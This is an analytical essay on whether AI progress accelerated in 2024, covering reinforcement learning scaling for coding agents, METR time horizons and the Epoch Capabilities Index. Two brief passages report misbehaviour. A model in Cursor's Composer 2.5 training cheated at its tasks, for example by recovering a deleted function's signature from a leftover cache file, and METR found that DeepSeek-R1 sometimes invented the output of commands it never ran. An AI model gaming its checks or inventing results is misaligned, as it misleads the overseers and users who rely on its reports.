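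The same seems to hold for code. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent called Composer, tested this in its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). It gave a Qwen coding model three different amounts of extra pretraining, then trained each version with the same reinforcement learning. The versions that predicted code better also earned higher rewards. Better pretraining therefore makes reinforcement learning more productive, and nobody can neatly divide the resulting progress between the two.

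Early results don't show whether a run's scores will keep rising in a straight line or soon level off. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps and found that a straight line and a curve that levels off fitted the data about equally well. They then continued to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The run trained only on maths stayed closer to the straight line. The run trained on maths and programming began to level off, and the straight line increasingly overestimated its scores. Predictions were reliable for maths benchmarks but less so for programming and planning. The paper also cites Meta's report of straight-line gains in training scores for its Muse Spark model.

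*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) argues against expecting scaling laws in every environment. In the survival game Craftax, no single straight line described the best achievable performance throughout training. Playing a game is very different from working on a code repository, but the result is a reason not to assume that curves from maths problems apply to software agents.

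### More rollouts or more projects

For agents, the return on compute depends heavily on what the developer uses it for. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, separately varied the number of environments, tasks and rollouts per task. They use "environment" for a project and its tools, apart from any particular task. With $p$ as the success rate and $L = -\log p$ as the loss, they fitted

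$$L = L_\infty + K D^{-\alpha},$$

where $D$ is the quantity they varied and $L_\infty$ is the loss that would remain however large $D$ became. The exponents below are for an 8-billion-parameter model on software tasks, tested on SWE-bench Verified. The last column follows from them, since halving the removable part of the loss takes growth by a factor of $2^{1/\alpha}$.

| What grows | $\alpha$ | Growth needed to halve the removable loss |
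|---|---|---|
| Environments | 0.39 | 6 times |
| Tasks | 0.24 | 18 times |
| Rollouts per task | 0.10 | about 1,000 times |

He and colleagues tested only a 32-fold range, so the figure of 1,000 is an extrapolation. The order was the same, however, in all 21 combinations of model, algorithm and subject. Most of the benefit of new environments came from new projects rather than from new tools or test formats in existing projects. The software experiment was small, with 128 environments from 11 repositories. Under the formula, a developer with ten times the compute should use about 2.2 times as many environments, 1.9 times as many tasks, a model 1.8 times as large and only 1.3 times as many rollouts per task.

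*Agent-World* (2026) reports a similar benefit for agents that use databases and web search. Their average score on four benchmarks rose from 18.4% without training environments to 38.5% with about 2,000. Most of the improvement came from the first 500.

Commercial coding agents provide larger but less transparent examples. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) describes a twentyfold increase in reinforcement learning on the same pretrained model, with scores on the company's own benchmark still rising. Because the benchmark is private, outsiders can't compare the rate of improvement with other developers' results. The preview of Cognition's SWE-1.6 scored 11% higher than SWE-1.5 on SWE-Bench Pro, after Baronio and colleagues had built the capacity for a hundred times as much compute. The run was unfinished and its scores were still rising, so this gain may not show the full return on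 the added compute.

Cursor never trains on the same task twice, which avoids one cause of the saturation in the maths experiments. During Composer 2's training, both the average score and the best score among several attempts improved, so the gains didn't come only from making the agent more consistent. But Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, reports that the model came to solve most of its training problems, so the company chose and generated harder ones during the run. It also used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2. In one kind of task, an agent removes a feature from a working project, and the model being trained has to rebuild it until the original tests pass. The model found new ways to cheat at this, such as recovering a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file.

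### At most one bit per rollout

One reason to expect poor returns is that a pass or fail contains very little information. If an agent succeeds with probability $p$, the result carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. That is 1 bit at a success rate of 50%, 0.47 bits at 10% and 0.08 bits at 1%, whether the rollout contains a thousand tokens or a million.

The philosopher Toby Ord compares how much information models get from reinforcement learning and from pretraining in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). For most of pretraining, each token provides roughly 3 bits that the model couldn't predict. A 10,000-token chain of thought with a pass or fail at the end provides at most 0.0001 bits per token. Ord guesses that an attempt at a long agentic task takes about a million tokens, in which case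 reinforcement learning would provide around a millionth as much information per unit of compute as pretraining.

Still, a small amount of reward information can be enough for a large improvement. Together AI's DeepSWE made about 100,000 attempts during training, so its rewards contained at most 100,000 bits, or about 13 kilobytes, but its score on SWE-bench Verified nearly doubled.

Ord accepts that the argument gives only an upper limit on what a model can learn, and that some information is worth more than the rest. For a coding agent, learning whether a program works is more useful than learning the exact wording of a hasty forum comment. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, replies that most of what a model learns in pretraining has nothing to do with fixing bugs, while every reward concerns success at the task.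 Reinforcement learning can therefore work quickly if a model needs only a small change, but it couldn't teach a model English from scratch. The essay also points out that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts gives it feedback on every token, yet works less well than policy gradients. Ord thinks reinforcement learning succeeds because it teaches narrow skills in depth, at the expense of breadth.

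Each gain may take a lot of compute because the information rate is low, but a low rate doesn't by itself flatten the scaling curve. The curve flattens only if the rate falls during training, as it does when tasks get longer. If rollouts become twice as long and still end in a single pass or fail, each bit of information takes twice as much compute. This makes it harder to train agents to work for days.

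Developers can get more out of each rollout by giving feedback on intermediate steps. In He and colleagues' experiments, adding at least three checks along the way made each rollout as useful as 1.4 to 2.1 ordinary ones. When training Composer 2.5, Cursor also gave feedback at the point of an error. If the model called a tool that didn't exist, for example, Cursor inserted a list of the available tools and computed the model's new next-token probabilities. It then trained the model towards those probabilities with the list removed. The correction applies to particular tokens, so it doesn't weaken as the rollout gets longer.

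### Ord's estimate of the slope

Information theory can't give the actual slope, so in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), Ord estimated it from OpenAI's charts. On the maths competition AIME, a hundredfold increase in o1's reinforcement learning compute raised the score from about 33% to 66%, while a hundredfold increase in inference compute raised it from about 20% to 80%. At the reinforcement learning rate, going from 20% to 80% would take a 10,000-fold increase. A later chart fits this estimate, showing the score rising from about 26% to 88% with a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute across o1 and o3.

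Ord then converts this into generations of GPT models, each of which used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before. Earlier estimates suggest that using 1,000 times as much inference compute gives an improvement similar to one generation. Reinforcement learning seems to need twice as many orders of magnitude as inference, so the same improvement would take a million times as much reinforcement learning compute.

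Ord argues that the first large increases in reinforcement learning compute brought gains for little extra total compute only because they started from almost nothing. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase in it makes total training compute 5.5 times as large. Ord expected at most one more tenfold increase after GPT-5 that would add little to the total.

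Epoch AI replies in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that these estimates rest on a few points read from charts with no numbers on the compute axis. Better methods can also make the slope steeper. In Khatri and colleagues' comparison, the best recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO, though at much smaller scales than o1 and o3. Epoch AI adds that OpenAI had little reason to use compute efficiently while reinforcement learning was a small part of the cost, and that later gains probably came largely from better and more varied environments.

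This objection matters because Ord's result is extremely sensitive to the slope. If each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute brought twice the improvement, the required increase would fall from a millionfold to a thousandfold. If compute grows fourfold a year, a millionfold increase takes ten years and a thousandfold increase takes five, while the hundredfold increase in pretraining compute that Ord treats as equivalent takes a little over three. So even with the steeper slope, reinforcement learning would bring improvements more slowly than pretraining once both have to grow at the same rate, if tasks and algorithms stay the same.

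The calculation is also weak evidence about software because its training curves show scores on a maths competition. Ord does cite a comparison of o3 and GPT-5 on SWE-bench, but OpenAI hasn't said how much reinforcement learning GPT-5 received, so the comparison can't confirm the slope.

### The share of training compute

How long developers can keep cheaply increasing reinforcement learning compute depends on how much of the training budget it already uses. Only a few developers have given any indication of that share.

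| Model | Reinforcement learning relative to pretraining | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, January 2025 | 3.75% | GPU-hours, cited by Khatri and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | About 20% | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra, by May 2025 | Under 1% | Epoch AI's estimate from GPU-hours |
| Phi-4-reasoning, by May 2025 | Under 0.01% | Epoch AI's estimate from training steps |
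| Grok 4, July 2025 | About equal | A chart from xAI's launch, read by Ord |
| Composer 1.5, February 2026 | Over 100% | Cursor, counting all training after pretraining |

The two DeepSeek figures show how rough such estimates are. The figure for R1-Zero, the version DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without demonstrations, comes from reported GPU-hours. Epoch AI's estimate for R1 depends on a guess that the training generated about 2 trillion tokens. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning both learned from the outputs of other reasoning models before reinforcement learning, so their very low shares don't mean that a leading model could be trained with so small a share.

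In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that every company was still spending little on reinforcement learning and that going from $0.1 million to $1 million brought huge gains. He said companies were already working to raise the spending to hundreds of millions and billions. By that October, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably spending almost as much on reinforcement learning as on pretraining. None of the three has published the figure, and only Cursor's entry in the table is for a model trained specifically on coding. The share of this spending that leading companies devote to multi-step software tasks is unknown.

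### Did the slowdown arrive?

In May 2025, Epoch AI predicted that if the compute used for reasoning training kept growing tenfold every few months, it would catch up with the largest training runs within about a year, and its growth would then slow to about fourfold a year. Only two months later, Grok 4 seems to have used as much compute for reasoning training as for pretraining, and by February 2026 Cursor had used more, so some companies quickly ran out of room to scale it cheaply. Outsiders can't check whether growth slowed at the leading companies too. A company can also postpone the limit by buying more chips. In May 2026, Cursor said it was training a new model with SpaceXAI using ten times as much total compute.

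Epoch AI thought that progress might slow as a result, but that it might also continue if better data and algorithms had produced most of the gains. The LessWrong post on METR's time horizons, from early 2026, gave a best guess of a slowdown during 2026 and a full return to the older pace in 2027.

No slowdown in general capability progress had appeared by November 2026, when the best model's score on Epoch AI's index was above the recent trend. METR's measure can't show whether progress has slowed, because its values for the newest models are higher than its tasks can reliably measure. The LessWrong forecast also has another year to run, and it allowed for the possibility that AI-assisted research would speed up progress instead.

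The continued progress is hard to explain if the acceleration came only from developers putting more compute into reinforcement learning. If each tenfold increase in that compute brought the same gain, a slowdown from tenfold growth every four months to fourfold growth a year would have cut the yearly gain by four fifths. Leading companies may have started with a smaller share of their compute in reinforcement learning than outsiders assumed, or increased their total compute faster. Results from He and colleagues and Cursor's experience also suggest that training on new projects and harder tasks can keep improving models after more rollouts on the old ones have stopped helping much.

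## Did AI progress speed up in 2024?

The main evidence that AI progress sped up in 2024 is that two measures, METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index, have risen faster since then. How much faster depends on the tasks, starting date and curve an analyst chooses, and many of the tests are now too easy for the best models.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years of experience on average, to do its tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the successful completion times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.

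METR fits a logistic curve to the results. If $t$ is the human time for a task, the curve has the form

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

Here $h$ is the 50% time horizon, because the formula gives one half when $t = h$, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If $h$ is two hours and $\beta$ is 1, the agent should complete 80% of 30-minute tasks, half of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

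The curve averages over very different tasks. GPT-5's horizon on the original tasks was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A task's length is therefore only a rough guide to how hard it is for an AI.

The human times are also questionable. METR's contractors have never seen the code, so they probably need longer than someone who works on it every day. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the sample of people was very small and biased, and that the tasks are unrealistic.

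If every estimate of how long a task takes a human is too long by the same factor, the horizons are too long but the doubling time is still right. An error that grows with task length would distort the doubling time too. If tasks that METR rates as ten times longer really take only eight times longer, a measured doubling time of 3.6 months would be a true doubling time of four months. For a true doubling time of seven months to look like 3.6, tasks rated ten times longer would have to take only 3.3 times longer.

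### From seven months to 3.6

METR found in a March 2025 paper that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Doubling every $T$ months means growing by a factor of $2^{12/T}$ a year, which is about 3.3 for seven months.

In January 2026, METR revised the tasks. It expanded the set from 170 to 228 and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It also removed or repaired tasks that were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. METR then measured 14 models again and compared the trends, with these results (the yearly growth follows from the doubling times):

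| Models released since | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (3.6 times a year) | 196 days (3.6 times a year) |
| 2023 | 165 days (4.6 times a year) | 131 days (6.9 times a year) |
| 2024 | 109 days (10 times a year) | 89 days (17 times a year) |

METR rounds the 196 days to seven months. On both sets of tasks, the trend gets steeper when the analysis starts later, so the revision made the acceleration look larger but didn't create it. The revision lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 55% and 11%, which made the trend steeper even though the models hadn't changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

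The differences are also within the margin of error. For models since 2023, the 95% interval is 129 to 211 days on the original tasks and 107 to 161 on the revised ones. METR gives no interval for the trend since 2024, which is based on even fewer models. The revised trend since 2019 still includes the old measurements of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, because METR didn't retest those models.

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that affects how steep the fitted curve can be. Such mistakes matter most for strong models, because a small error in the slope can cause a large error in the horizon when most of the tasks are shorter than the horizon. For example, if an agent completes 90% of one-hour tasks, the formula gives a horizon of nine hours when the slope $\beta$ is 1 and almost 16 hours when $\beta$ is 0.8.

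METR's next major update came in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth a year. This is almost the same as the 109 days that the original tasks gave for models since 2024. It is longer than the 89 days from the revised tasks, so the 89-day estimate was probably low partly because of its small sample.

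### Where the scale is least reliable

METR can locate a model's 50% point only if it has some tasks that the model usually completes and some that it usually fails. By early 2026 it was running out of tasks that the best models failed. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the expanded set as nearly saturated.

For example, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At one doubling every 3.6 months, that interval covers about 13 months of progress. At its lower end, Opus 4.6 would be no better than Opus 4.5, whose January estimate was also 5.3 hours. The human completion times are also least reliable in this range, because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. METR's warning about values above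 16 hours dates from May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

The estimate for Opus 4.6 was twice that for GPT-5.2, which had come out only two months earlier. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, thinks this result did a lot to create the impression that progress was accelerating in early 2026, and that the acceleration may have been a statistical artifact. Cotra, who works at METR, also distrusts the exact number, but she still concluded that her January forecast of a best horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year was too cautious.

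The time-horizon scale is also distorted for shorter tasks. METR's curve assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human takes to do it. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) dropped this assumption and analysed results for 26 AIs on the 228 tasks. Between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the AIs. A model therefore needs much less improvement to raise its time horizon from three minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

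The best models crossed this easy stretch in 2023 and 2024. On the revised tasks, GPT-4 had a horizon of under four minutes in March 2023, GPT-4o had five or six minutes in May 2024, and OpenAI's o1 had about 40 minutes that December. Some of the rise between May and December 2024, the year of the supposed acceleration, came from the uneven scale.

Comparing only models between the easy stretch and the saturated top avoids both problems. Lee gives figures of 40 minutes for o1 and three hours for GPT-5, which was released less than eight months later. That is a doubling about every three and a half months, close to METR's latest trend. Two models are too few to establish a growth rate, but the fast pace evidently doesn't depend on Opus 4.6 or on the easy stretch.

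METR's November 2026 update tries to fix how it measures the strongest models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks estimated to take people far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended tasks, some of which require judgement. Longer tasks give the strongest models more chances to fail, which METR needs to set an upper limit on their time horizons. But timing people on long tasks is expensive, so the better the models get, the more METR has to rely on guesses about how long the tasks would take people.

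### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins many tests

Most benchmarks are useful for only a short time. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, point out that a test can't show which of two models is better if both score 0% or both score 100%. Models improve quickly, so they soon pass through the range of scores between those extremes on any one test.

The index gets around this by linking easy and hard tests through models that took both. As a made-up example, take an old benchmark with a difficulty of 125 and a new one with a difficulty of 150, both with a steepness of 0.2. The formula for the index then gives these expected scores:

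| Model's capability | Old benchmark | New benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 73% | 2% |
| 140 | 95% | 12% |
| 150 | 99% | 50% |

Going from 140 to 150 barely changes a model's score on the old test but changes its score on the new one a lot. Epoch AI uses the scores to estimate the model capabilities and test difficulties that best reproduce all of the scores at once. A model that scores 95% on the old test and 12% on the new one shows how much harder the new test is, so Epoch AI can compare a 2023 model with a 2026 model even if they were never run on the same test.

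The estimates change as new results come in. Between two versions of Epoch AI's table, GPT-5.2 rose from 152.0 to 153.3 and Gemini 3 Pro fell from 154.0 to 153.1, which reversed their order. A difference of about a point between leading models therefore means little.

### Two ways to compare the pace

Using scores up to the end of 2025, Epoch AI found that the best score on the index had grown almost twice as fast over the previous two years as over the two years before that. It estimated that the pace increased by 90% in April 2024. For METR's time horizon, it found that the pace increased by 40% in October 2024, which would shorten the doubling time from seven months to five.

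There is very little data from before the break. Between GPT-3.5 in March 2022 and April 2024, only GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus set new records in Epoch AI's table. The estimate of the old pace, and therefore the 90% figure, depends heavily on how well a few tests measured those models.

In September 2026, Epoch AI compared how fast reasoning and non-reasoning models had improved. The best reasoning models had gained 14 points a year since o1-mini and o1-preview appeared in September 2024. The best non-reasoning models had gained 6 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

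That slower line averages two very different years. The record for models without reasoning rose only from 126.2 for GPT-4 to 126.5 for Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. It then rose 11 points in a year, to 137.6 for GPT-4.5. So even these models improved much faster in 2024 than in 2023, and nearly as fast as reasoning models have since. GPT-4's score is uncertain, with a 90% interval from 121 to 130, so the first year may not have been as flat as it looks. But METR's figures for GPT-4 and GPT-4o also show little progress in that period. An analysis that starts with GPT-4 starts just before a slow year, which makes the later progress look more like a break in the trend.

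The two measures agree fairly well on the later pace. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% time horizon. By that rule, 14 points a year means a doubling every 4.3 months, or sevenfold growth a year. Six points a year means a doubling every ten months, or 2.3-fold growth a year. The rule comes from models that appear on both scales, so the agreement is a consistency check rather than independent evidence.

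### Eight curves and four measures

A straight line with a break is only one way to describe faster progress. METR had compared a few alternatives in its March 2025 paper and found that exponential growth fitted time horizons much better than linear growth or a hyperbola, which shoots up to infinity at a finite date. In April 2026, with another year of data, Epoch AI ran a broader comparison in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*

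It used four measures. The first two were the ECI and the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon on the revised tasks. The third was an index that Epoch AI built, in much the same way as the ECI, from several maths benchmarks, including FrontierMath and practice problems for the AIME competition. The fourth was a similar index for WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems.

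Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, where $t$ is time in years and the other letters are numbers chosen to fit the data:

| Curve | Form | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | $a + bt$ | Constant pace |
| Reasoning split | A separate line for each kind of model | A jump and a new pace with reasoning models |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two that meet | At most one change of pace, at a date chosen from the data |
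| Log-augmented line | $a + t(b + c\ln t)$ | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | $a + bt + ct^2$ | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | $a + b(t+t_0)^p$, with $p > 1$ | Acceleration whose strength depends on $p$ |
| Exponential | $a + be^{ct}$ | A pace that grows by a fixed percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | $a + b/(t_0 - t)$ | Infinite capability at the date $t_0$ |

Since the METR measure is already a logarithm, the exponential curve would mean there that the doubling time keeps shrinking.

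A curve with more parameters usually fits past data better, even if it only follows the noise. Epoch AI therefore judged the curves by how well they predicted the scores of models they hadn't been fitted to. For the ECI, it first fitted the curves to models up to June 2024 and used them to predict the scores of later ones. It then added the next model, refitted every curve, and repeated this to the end of the data. It measured prediction errors over several periods but chose six months ahead as the main test.

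The analysis also used four versions of the data. One included only models that set a record, and another only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two used the best score available on each day, either holding it flat until the next record or drawing a line between records. The latter prevents more frequent releases from looking like faster progress. The broad conclusions were the same in every version.

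Progress on the ECI, the time horizon and the maths index accelerated compared with a single straight line from 2023 onwards. Across these three measures, fitting separate trends for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as other models, so both the jump $J$ and the change in slope $d$, used earlier to describe a step change, were positive.

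On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted results best. The benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that progress there may not have accelerated because recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such restricted conditions. If so, faster progress on other programming tests may depend on letting models use tools and work over many steps. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a real acceleration.

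### What the curves can't settle

The first fits used only four or five data points. Epoch AI tested how much the rankings depended on single models by removing one observation at a time, or a tenth of the days in the daily versions, and checking whether another curve became the best fit. Several accelerating curves fit almost as well as the reasoning split on each measure. Epoch AI calls the method approximate and gives no precise growth rate.

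Whether reasoning models' scores on the ECI show steady or accelerating progress depends on which model comes first in the comparison. The record rose at about 15 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and at about the same rate from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. But o1-mini was a small model, and an analyst might reasonably start with the full version of o1, released three months later. The first rate then falls to 11.5 points a year, so the data show progress still accelerating.

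The reasoning split implies that progress sped up once and then continues at a constant, higher rate, while the exponential curve and the hyperbola imply that every year will be faster than the last. The curves' predictions six months ahead are too similar to tell apart reliably with results from only a few new models.

Cross-validation also can't remove hindsight from the choice of curves. By 2026 it was well known that reasoning models had changed the field, so it was natural to give them their own line, but a forecaster in early 2024 wouldn't have known to include it. The three measures that accelerated also cover many of the same models and lean towards programming and maths, so they are weaker evidence than three independent measures would be.

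Models released in the months after the study haven't settled whether the pace of progress is constant or increasing. A straight line through the record-setting reasoning models in Epoch AI's September table reaches about 160 in late April 2026 and 164 at the end of July. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 in April, slightly above the line. Claude Fable 5 raised the record by less than a point in June, to 162.5, which was slightly below the line by the end of July. Both gaps are within the uncertainty of the scores.

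## What would tell this training apart from other causes of the speed-up?

AI companies changed several things between early 2024 and early 2025, and any of them could have sped up progress. They began using reinforcement learning on software tasks, but also on reasoning in general, including maths problems that involve no tools. Their models started writing much more text per task, which uses more inference compute. Pretraining may have become larger or used better data. Better scaffolds may have got more work out of models no more capable than before. AI-assisted research could have sped up any of these changes, so it needs separate evidence.

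These causes can all be at work together, but they leave different traces:

| Cause | When progress should speed up | Models with the same base | Tests without written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on software tasks | With the first heavily trained agents | Large gains on agent tasks, smaller ones elsewhere | Better habits and tool use remain |
| Reinforcement learning on reasoning | From September 2024, with o1-preview | Large gains on maths and science questions | Much of the gain disappears |
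| More inference compute | When models start writing more | No gain if both models write equally long answers | No gain |
| More or better pretraining | With new base models | No gain | The gain remains |
| Better scaffolds | When developers adopt them | Older models gain too, if they get the new scaffold | No gain on questions answered without tools |

### When did the pace change?

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, so reasoning models can't have caused an acceleration that began before then. Epoch AI dates the acceleration to April 2024 on its own index and to October 2024 on METR's time horizon. But in thousands of refits of METR's data, each fitting two connected lines after leaving out a random fifth of the leading models, the median break falls in late April 2024. Half of the breaks fall between late February and early May, and about one in twenty falls at the start of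 2023 or earlier. The refits share most of the same few models, so this spread probably understates the uncertainty.

An early break doesn't rule out reasoning models, because this kind of fit forces the two lines to meet. Suppose that capability jumped by $J$ points at time $t_0$ and then grew faster than before by $d$ points a year. Extended backwards, the new line crosses the old one at

$$t^* = t_0 - \frac{J}{d}.$$

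If one straight line is fitted to the record-setting reasoning models in Epoch AI's September 2026 table and another to the record-setting models of other kinds, the reasoning line is almost five points higher in September 2024, when o1-preview came out, and rises almost eight points a year faster. The two lines therefore cross in February 2024, about seven months before that release. A fit that requires the lines to meet at the break could put the break in the spring of 2024 even if nothing changed until September.

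Something probably changed before September, though. As the previous section showed, models without long chains of thought gained 11 points on the index in the year after Claude 3 Opus. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all set records in that year. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, from its cheaper line of models, overtook the September version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which suggests that the improvement came from better data or training methods rather than size. The kind of reasoning training that produces long chains of thought can't explain all of these gains.

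Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 20 June 2024, may be an early case of training on software tasks. A fitted break falls between the last models on the old trend and the first ones on the new, so a June release fits a break in April or May. The upgraded version, released on 22 October, fits the later date that Epoch AI found for METR's measure. But nobody outside Anthropic knows how much agentic reinforcement learning either version had. If this training became substantial only with the October version, it came too late to explain a break in the spring.

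The index can't settle this either. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 134.3, up from 130 for the original four months earlier, a rate of almost 13 points a year. But the 90% interval for the upgraded model runs from 129.9 to 138.7, so the data are compatible with no gain.

### Reasoning training on a fixed base

Pairs of models that share a base are more informative than dates, because both models in a pair have the same pretraining. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on the same base as DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI scores V3 at 133.1 and R1, released less than a month later, at 139.7, and the 90% intervals don't overlap. Models without reasoning improved by six points a year, and at that pace this gain would have taken about 13 months.

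The comparison may understate what reasoning training adds. Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek partly trained V3 on the outputs of an earlier reasoning model, so V3 already had some of the benefit. DeepSeek also updated V3 in March 2025, and the new version, which is not a reasoning model, scored 137.1. If the update changed only the later stages of training, about 60% of R1's lead over the original V3 could be gained without long chains of thought.

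DeepSeek used little reinforcement learning on software engineering for R1, so comparing the V3 and R1 scores isolates the effect of reasoning training, not of training on software tasks. The comparison can still be used to test whether reasoning training by itself also produces better agents.

METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) gives R1 a time horizon of about 35 minutes on 76 agent tasks, barely longer than V3's 33 minutes. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb that the horizon doubles with every five index points, R1's 6.6-point gain over V3 should have multiplied the horizon by 2.5, to more than 80 minutes. R1 improved on V3 by 30 percentage points on LiveCodeBench, which sets self-contained programming problems, but by only seven on SWE-bench Verified. It could often write a medium-length program in one attempt, but it sometimes invented the result of a command it had never run, and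 it was bad at recovering from its own mistakes.

Part of this weakness may have come from how METR tested R1. R1 had no built-in support for calling tools, so METR told it to write its commands in marked blocks of text. The scaffold also removed R1's earlier reasoning from the history. METR noticeably improved R1's results by adjusting the scaffold for less than a week, and speculated that basic training as an agent could improve them significantly.

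OpenAI's reasoning training appears to have carried over to agent tasks much better than DeepSeek's. METR found a far larger gap between GPT-4o and o1-preview than between V3 and R1. The difference could come from agent tasks in OpenAI's training, from better training of other kinds, or from a different base model. OpenAI hasn't said exactly what it built o1 from.

### What a larger model added

GPT-4.5 comes closest to a test of pretraining alone. OpenAI (2025) described it as the company's largest model yet, with pretraining scaled up further and later training similar to GPT-4o's. It scored 137.6 on Epoch AI's index in February 2025, eight points above the latest GPT-4o, but the full version of o1 had already reached 142.7 in December 2024. The extra pretraining helped a lot, but reasoning training had helped more.

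Epoch AI estimated how much pretraining compute it would have taken to match o1. It fitted an S-shaped curve to the pretraining compute and benchmark scores of OpenAI's GPT models, then found where o1's score falls on the curve. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, o1 at high effort did as well as the curve predicts for a model with about nine times GPT-4o's pretraining compute. This is close to the rough central estimate of ten times mentioned earlier.

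GPT-4.5 allows a rough check. OpenAI hasn't published its compute, but if it used ten times as much as GPT-4o, that increase added about 8.3 points on the index. At that rate, matching o1's 13.3-point lead over GPT-4o would take a fortyfold increase. This estimate depends on the guess about compute and on the assumption that none of GPT-4.5's improvement came from better data. Both calculations also include the benefit of o1's longer thinking.

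These models rank differently on agent tasks. In METR's pre-release tests, GPT-4.5 had a longer time horizon than GPT-4o but a shorter one than o1 and the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Longterm Wiki's copy of METR's account, *METR's GPT-4.5 pre-deployment evaluations*.

| Model | Likely main advantage | Epoch AI's index | METR's agent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | – | 133.1 | 33 minutes |
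| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | Perhaps training as an agent | 134.3 | Much better than R1 |
| GPT-4.5 | Larger pretraining | 137.6 | Worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning training | 139.7 | 35 minutes |
| o1 | Reasoning training | 142.7 | Better than V3 and GPT-4.5 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores below GPT-4.5 and R1 on the general index but above both on agent tasks. Neither GPT-4.5's very large pretraining run nor R1's reasoning training produced the same skill at multi-step work. Agentic reinforcement learning would explain Sonnet's advantage well, but so would supervised fine-tuning on recorded sessions of people or models using a computer, or pretraining on more data of that kind. The comparison is therefore good evidence that agent skills need their own training, but weaker evidence that the training has to be reinforcement learning.

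### Better scaffolds

METR's tests of V3 also show how much a scaffold can matter. V3 tended to behave like a chatbot and sometimes repeated the same failed action many times. *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (METR, 2025) reports that METR's basic scaffold worked well for most leading models but was not enough for V3, and that a more elaborate scaffold called Triframe improved V3's results significantly. At each step, Triframe has the model write a plan and propose six possible actions, three of which ignore the plan. The model then scores each action twice, and the scaffold carries out the one with the highest average score.

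Even with Triframe, V3 only did about as well as the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The elaborate scaffold seems to have made up for some missing agent training, and models already trained as agents should need less of this help. If scaffolds were the main cause of the acceleration, 2023 models would perform nearly as well as 2025 models when both used the newest scaffold. METR hasn't published a systematic test of this, because it chooses the scaffold that works best for each model.

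Scaffolds also can't explain faster progress on maths and science questions that models answer without tools. They are consistent with the results on WeirdML, the one measure on which Epoch AI found no acceleration, because it gives models no external tools. If better pretraining were behind the speed-up, progress on WeirdML should have accelerated too. Training on agent tasks or better scaffolds should have had little effect on its pace, but this is a weak test because there is only one year of earlier results.

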